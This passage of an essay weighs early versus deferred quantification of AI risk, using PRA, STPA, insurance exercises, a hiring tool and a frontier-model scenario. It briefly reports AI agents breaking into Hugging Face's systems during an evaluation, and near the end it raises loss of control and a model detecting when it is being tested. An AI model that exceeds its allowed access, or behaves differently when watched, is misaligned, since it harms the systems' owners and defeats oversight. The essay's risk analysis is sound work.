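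Her work also includes the best example of an important early decision made without probabilities. For a NASA study of future crewed missions, her team had to help engineers compare hundreds of possible designs, all involving new technology. The team assessed how well engineers could mitigate each hazard instead of how likely it was. Experts rated each mitigation's effectiveness from 1 to 4 and its cost and difficulty as low, medium or high, and software combined these ratings with severity into one score per design. Engineers could then weigh safety alongside factors such as mass.

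The scores were weighted averages of ordinal ratings, which is the arithmetical fault Krisper found in FMEA, so the ranking may partly reflect how the team numbered its categories. Such a ranking can identify the safest design but can't establish that it is safe enough to fly. A developer deciding whether to train a model at all needs to know whether the model would be safe enough.

### Will the numbers come in time?

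As far as evidence is concerned, it is reasonable to hope that analysts can produce the numbers later. Leveson expects likelihood ratings to improve as engineers settle the design and test it, and an AI developer learns a lot from its first checkpoints.

However, a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation.

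Developers may also never do the work they postpone. Stelling and colleagues describe a framework whose developer hopes to encourage research on "the quantification of risks and benefits" but gives no numerical risk tolerance. They scored the framework at 10% for combining scenarios with probabilities and 0% for a fully quantitative tolerance. A developer can meet the pre-release deadline in the EU's Code of Practice without producing the missing numbers, because the Code accepts an estimate in words.

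Deferring detailed quantification could mean a very long wait. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) warns that a mature understanding of AI's risks and how to reduce them could easily take decades. It suggests that companies adopt rough practices early and revise them repeatedly. Some have done this with if-then commitments, which are promises to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain capability. Many of these commitments are vague, and the companies openly call them preliminary.

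A developer can meet most of these objections by writing down what will end the delay (a benchmark score, a date, the first use by staff), who will then do the analysis, and what happens if the analysis isn't ready. The last condition matters most. If the release has to wait for the analysis, everyone who wants the release has a reason to get the analysis finished instead of letting the deadline pass.

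### Misleading numbers and misleading words

Safety engineers have long distrusted early risk numbers. *Risk Estimation and the Therac-25 Accidents* (2020) repeats two warnings from Leveson and Clark Turner's 1993 investigation of a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses. William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, compared risk data to a captured spy, who will say anything if tortured long enough. E. A. Ryder of Britain's Health and Safety Executive thought the numbers game "should only be played in private between consenting adults", because others would misinterpret the results. Touzet and colleagues call the underlying problem quantitative bias, the tendency to give too much weight to numbers, especially precise-looking ones, even when their accuracy is doubtful.

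People may also quote a number as the answer to a question it doesn't answer. Baum gives the example of existential catastrophe, which Beard and colleagues define as at least the collapse of civilisation. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a nuclear war in the next century, and a 20% chance that such a war would end civilisation. The chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war is then 2%. An analyst who stops at 10% has estimated only the chance of a war. According to Baum, most of the studies that Beard and colleagues surveyed stopped at this point.

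Verbal risk ratings are no safer than numerical ones. The official Black Hawk assessment rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable. The STPA team found realistic and fairly likely ways for this failure to happen, and did the same for every other failure the assessment had dismissed as improbable. A new naval vessel also entered service based on its official risk assessment, after the people responsible ignored the STPA results. Within two months it collided with a nuclear submarine, apparently in much the way the STPA analysis had described. Both accounts come from Leveson, who is promoting her own method and calls the evidence anecdotal, but after the 737 MAX it is hard to dispute that verbal ratings can give false comfort.

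Vague words are also harder to correct. Murray and colleagues point out that a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase the damage from cyber attacks is almost impossible to refute. If analysts instead predict a tenfold increase and yearly losses stay flat, they know they have to review the risk model. Jackson and colleagues have a related complaint about "meaningful uplift", a phrase companies use in their thresholds for biological weapons. The phrase identifies the right concern but is too vague to enforce consistently.

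A bad number can still do more damage than a vague word, because people can multiply it, compare it with a limit and repeat it without its range. Ryder's joke contains a workable rule for early estimates, which is that a company should use them internally to choose between precautions and not offer them to the public as proof of safety. Outsiders can't check internal estimates, but a developer could reduce this problem by recording each one and publishing it later, next to what happened.

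### What early estimates are good for

Touzet and colleagues give four reasons to quantify AI risk. Numbers make it easier to compare scenarios and to weigh risks against benefits. They help analysts identify the steps at which AI adds most to the harm, where a safeguard would be most useful. Analysts can break a numerical estimate into factors, compare it with later data and decide what to study next. They can also state how confident they are in the estimate. Murray and colleagues add that people can compare a numerical estimate with risks in other industries and see more precisely where they disagree.

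Most of these reasons apply equally to an estimate made the week before release, but two favour starting early. A developer that knows during planning which step of an attack matters most has time to build a safeguard and a test for that step. A developer can also learn from its forecasts only if it writes them down before the outcome. Suppose it gives each of its next five models a 20% chance of passing a dangerous hacking threshold during training, and four of them pass. If the forecasts were right and independent, this would happen less than 1 time in 100, so the developer has learned that it underestimates its own models.

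### Pricing disasters in advance

Analysts can sometimes estimate a loss long before they can estimate its probability. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, want the US government to copy the Treasury's annual terrorism exercise. The Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers to estimate the total loss and how it would be split between them and the government, which pays most of the losses above a certain level. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a cargo plane full of fuel over data centres in Virginia, while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week.

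All but the smallest insurers have been required to participate since 2017, and at least 90% respond. The estimated loss from one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, was more than $240 billion. The terrorism insurance programme spends $4 million to $7 million a year, so cost would be a weak objection to an AI version of similar size.

The exercise also partly avoids the problem of missing information. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the Treasury supplies the scenario $s_i$ and the insurers supply the damage $x_i$, but nobody has to supply the probability $p_i$. A week without cloud services costs a hospital about the same whether terrorists or an AI agent caused the failure, so insurers could estimate the losses from many AI disasters before the model that might cause them exists.

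Without probabilities, however, a developer can't use the results to check whether a risk is within its tolerance or whether a safeguard is worth its price. Carpenter and colleagues also expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. That seems doubtful, because the insurers assume the attack has happened when they calculate the loss and don't test whether it could happen.

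The scenarios may be more useful than the loss estimates attached to them. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that the main obstacle to analysing catastrophic AI risk is that analysts cannot list the possible catastrophes, partly because people infer future risks from past experience. Writing a new scenario every year can lengthen the list, and it prompts people to think of countermeasures even if the loss estimates are poor.

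Insurers themselves are wary of AI. EconoFact notes that they lack reliable data for predicting large AI losses, and that in 2025 OpenAI reportedly could not buy as much cover as it might need for lawsuits. Carpenter and colleagues reply that people considered terrorism uninsurable in the autumn of 2001, yet a thriving market for terrorism insurance now exists. But the government pays for most of the worst losses in that market, so the market doesn't show that insurers have learned to price rare attacks.

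### Doubts about probabilities at any stage

Some critics doubt that waiting will ever produce good numbers. PRA usually combines the failures of parts, but in many modern accidents no part fails. When American fighter pilots shot down friendly Black Hawks in 1994, the accident involved a loss of communication between the helicopter crews, the fighters and the air controllers. The official risk matrix for the upgraded helicopter still omitted such a loss of communication, while the STPA included it. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) extends the criticism to most safety engineering tools, including fault trees and standard PRA, arguing that they are 50 to 70 years old and rest on assumptions that no longer cover all the causes of accidents.

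A slide presentation from AVIATE (2024) states without qualification that PRA does not work for software or new technology. It cites two scientific evaluations, one from the 1980s and one from 2002, in which results varied by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Before Challenger, the risk estimates of NASA's managers and engineers also differed by a factor of 1,000. If that much variation were normal, a PRA could settle only decisions in which one option was far better than the others. The presenter also reports that every accident they had seen had a PRA which "showed they could not happen". This is weaker evidence, because people who study accidents rarely look at systems that had no accidents. The Shuttle is a counterexample to this pessimism about PRA, since every estimate after Challenger was within a factor of four of the actual record.

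On software alone, the critics have credible support. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes aviation software guidance that does not recommend any method of predicting reliability from development data, because the available methods had not produced results that deserved confidence. Leveson goes further and thinks that hazard analysis can find problems but never prove that none remain, according to *All we can do is find problems* (2020), an account of one of her talks. She wants engineers to use it to write safety requirements during design instead of trying to prove that a finished system is safe.

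Leveson suggests replacing likelihood in risk ratings with the strength of the available controls, grouped into four ranks. The strongest controls eliminate a cause through design. The second rank makes the cause less frequent, the third detects it and limits the damage, and the fourth consists of training and procedures. For the coding agent, the company could withhold permission to delete records, require the agent to work in small batches, keep backups, or tell employees to read every command carefully. The company can rank these options during planning without knowing any failure rates.

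The weakness is that the strength of a control doesn't show how often people will need it. A control that stops 99% of 1,000 dangerous commands lets 10 through, while one that stops only 50% of two lets one through. Leveson concedes that her method assumes a link between control strength and likelihood. She defends it as better than applying old hardware failure rates to new systems and inventing probabilities for everything else.

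Her critique applies to some AI risks more than others. Jackson and colleagues agree that classical PRA fits large language models poorly, because it assumes that analysts can specify most failures in advance. The problem is worst for loss of control, in which the model itself does something nobody foresaw. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, who appears to work on the quantification project, says the team is taking a much more qualitative approach to that risk. Cybercrime is easier to quantify because criminals using AI follow steps that investigators have seen many times, and the estimates don't depend on listing the ways a component might break.

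If Leveson is right about loss of control, the deferral argument fails because developers would be waiting for numbers that never become credible. They would do better to spend the time on design.

### A narrow hiring tool

Suppose a company wants software to screen job applications. It has thousands of old applications on file, so most of the information exists before the tool does. Fairness is also easy to measure with existing toolkits, several of which Piorkowski and colleagues list. Say the tool recommends 30% of the men and 24% of the women in a test. If men and women had the same underlying chance of being recommended, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in three with 100 applicants of each sex, but only about one time in 400 with 1,000 of each.

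Waiting to choose a fairness measure could do harm. Researchers have proposed more than 70, so a company that picks one after seeing the results can probably find one on which its tool looks good. The law may not prevent this. New York City's law on AI in hiring, as Piorkowski and colleagues describe it, requires independent audits for bias and public results, but sets no threshold for passing. The company should therefore choose its measure and its limit during planning.

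Choosing well still requires a qualitative assessment. Someone has to ask whether the past hiring decisions the tool learns from were fair, and a predefined set of tests could easily miss that.

### A frontier model in planning

A company planning a frontier model has much less evidence. Suppose its experts put the chance that the model will pass a dangerous hacking threshold between 10% and 60%, and the yearly damage if it does between $50 million and $5 billion. The expected loss is then anywhere from $5 million to $3 billion a year. The company can still use this wide range to decide whether to build a logging system that costs $2 million a year and prevents at least half of the damage. Even at the bottom of the range, the system would save an expected $2.5 million a year, so the company should build it.

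The company can't tell from the range whether to pay $200 million a year for a monitoring team that would prevent 80% of the damage, and more expert work wouldn't settle the question. Even if the experts could establish that the damage would be exactly $500 million, the team would save between $40 million and $240 million, depending on whether the model turns out to be dangerous. The company can find that out only by training the model. It can hire the team later, so it loses little by waiting, and the case for deferring a detailed risk model is strong.

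The argument for deferral is much weaker for safeguards that take a long time to build, such as protection against theft of the model. The company has to decide on those now, using the rough range. It should also write down which checkpoint result will trigger the detailed analysis, since the range includes outcomes in which it would not want to continue training without that analysis.

### The same model before release

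Months later, tests show that the model has passed the threshold, and the experts narrow their estimate of the yearly damage without the monitoring team to between $100 million and $1 billion. The team would cost $200 million and save between $80 million and $800 million, so it is worth hiring if the damage would exceed $250 million. Under the deferral argument, detailed quantification should be reserved for close decisions like this one. The company can now measure how often its filters miss a dangerous request, pay experts to examine the steps that matter most, and limit release to known customers until that work is done.

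The same tests may provide little evidence about loss of control, especially if the model can detect when it is being tested. If estimates of that risk still differ by a factor of 1,000, another month of analysis is unlikely to reconcile them, and the company has no later stage to which it can postpone the question. It can still assess whether its access controls and shut-off switches would contain a misbehaving model, and keep the model off the market if they would not.
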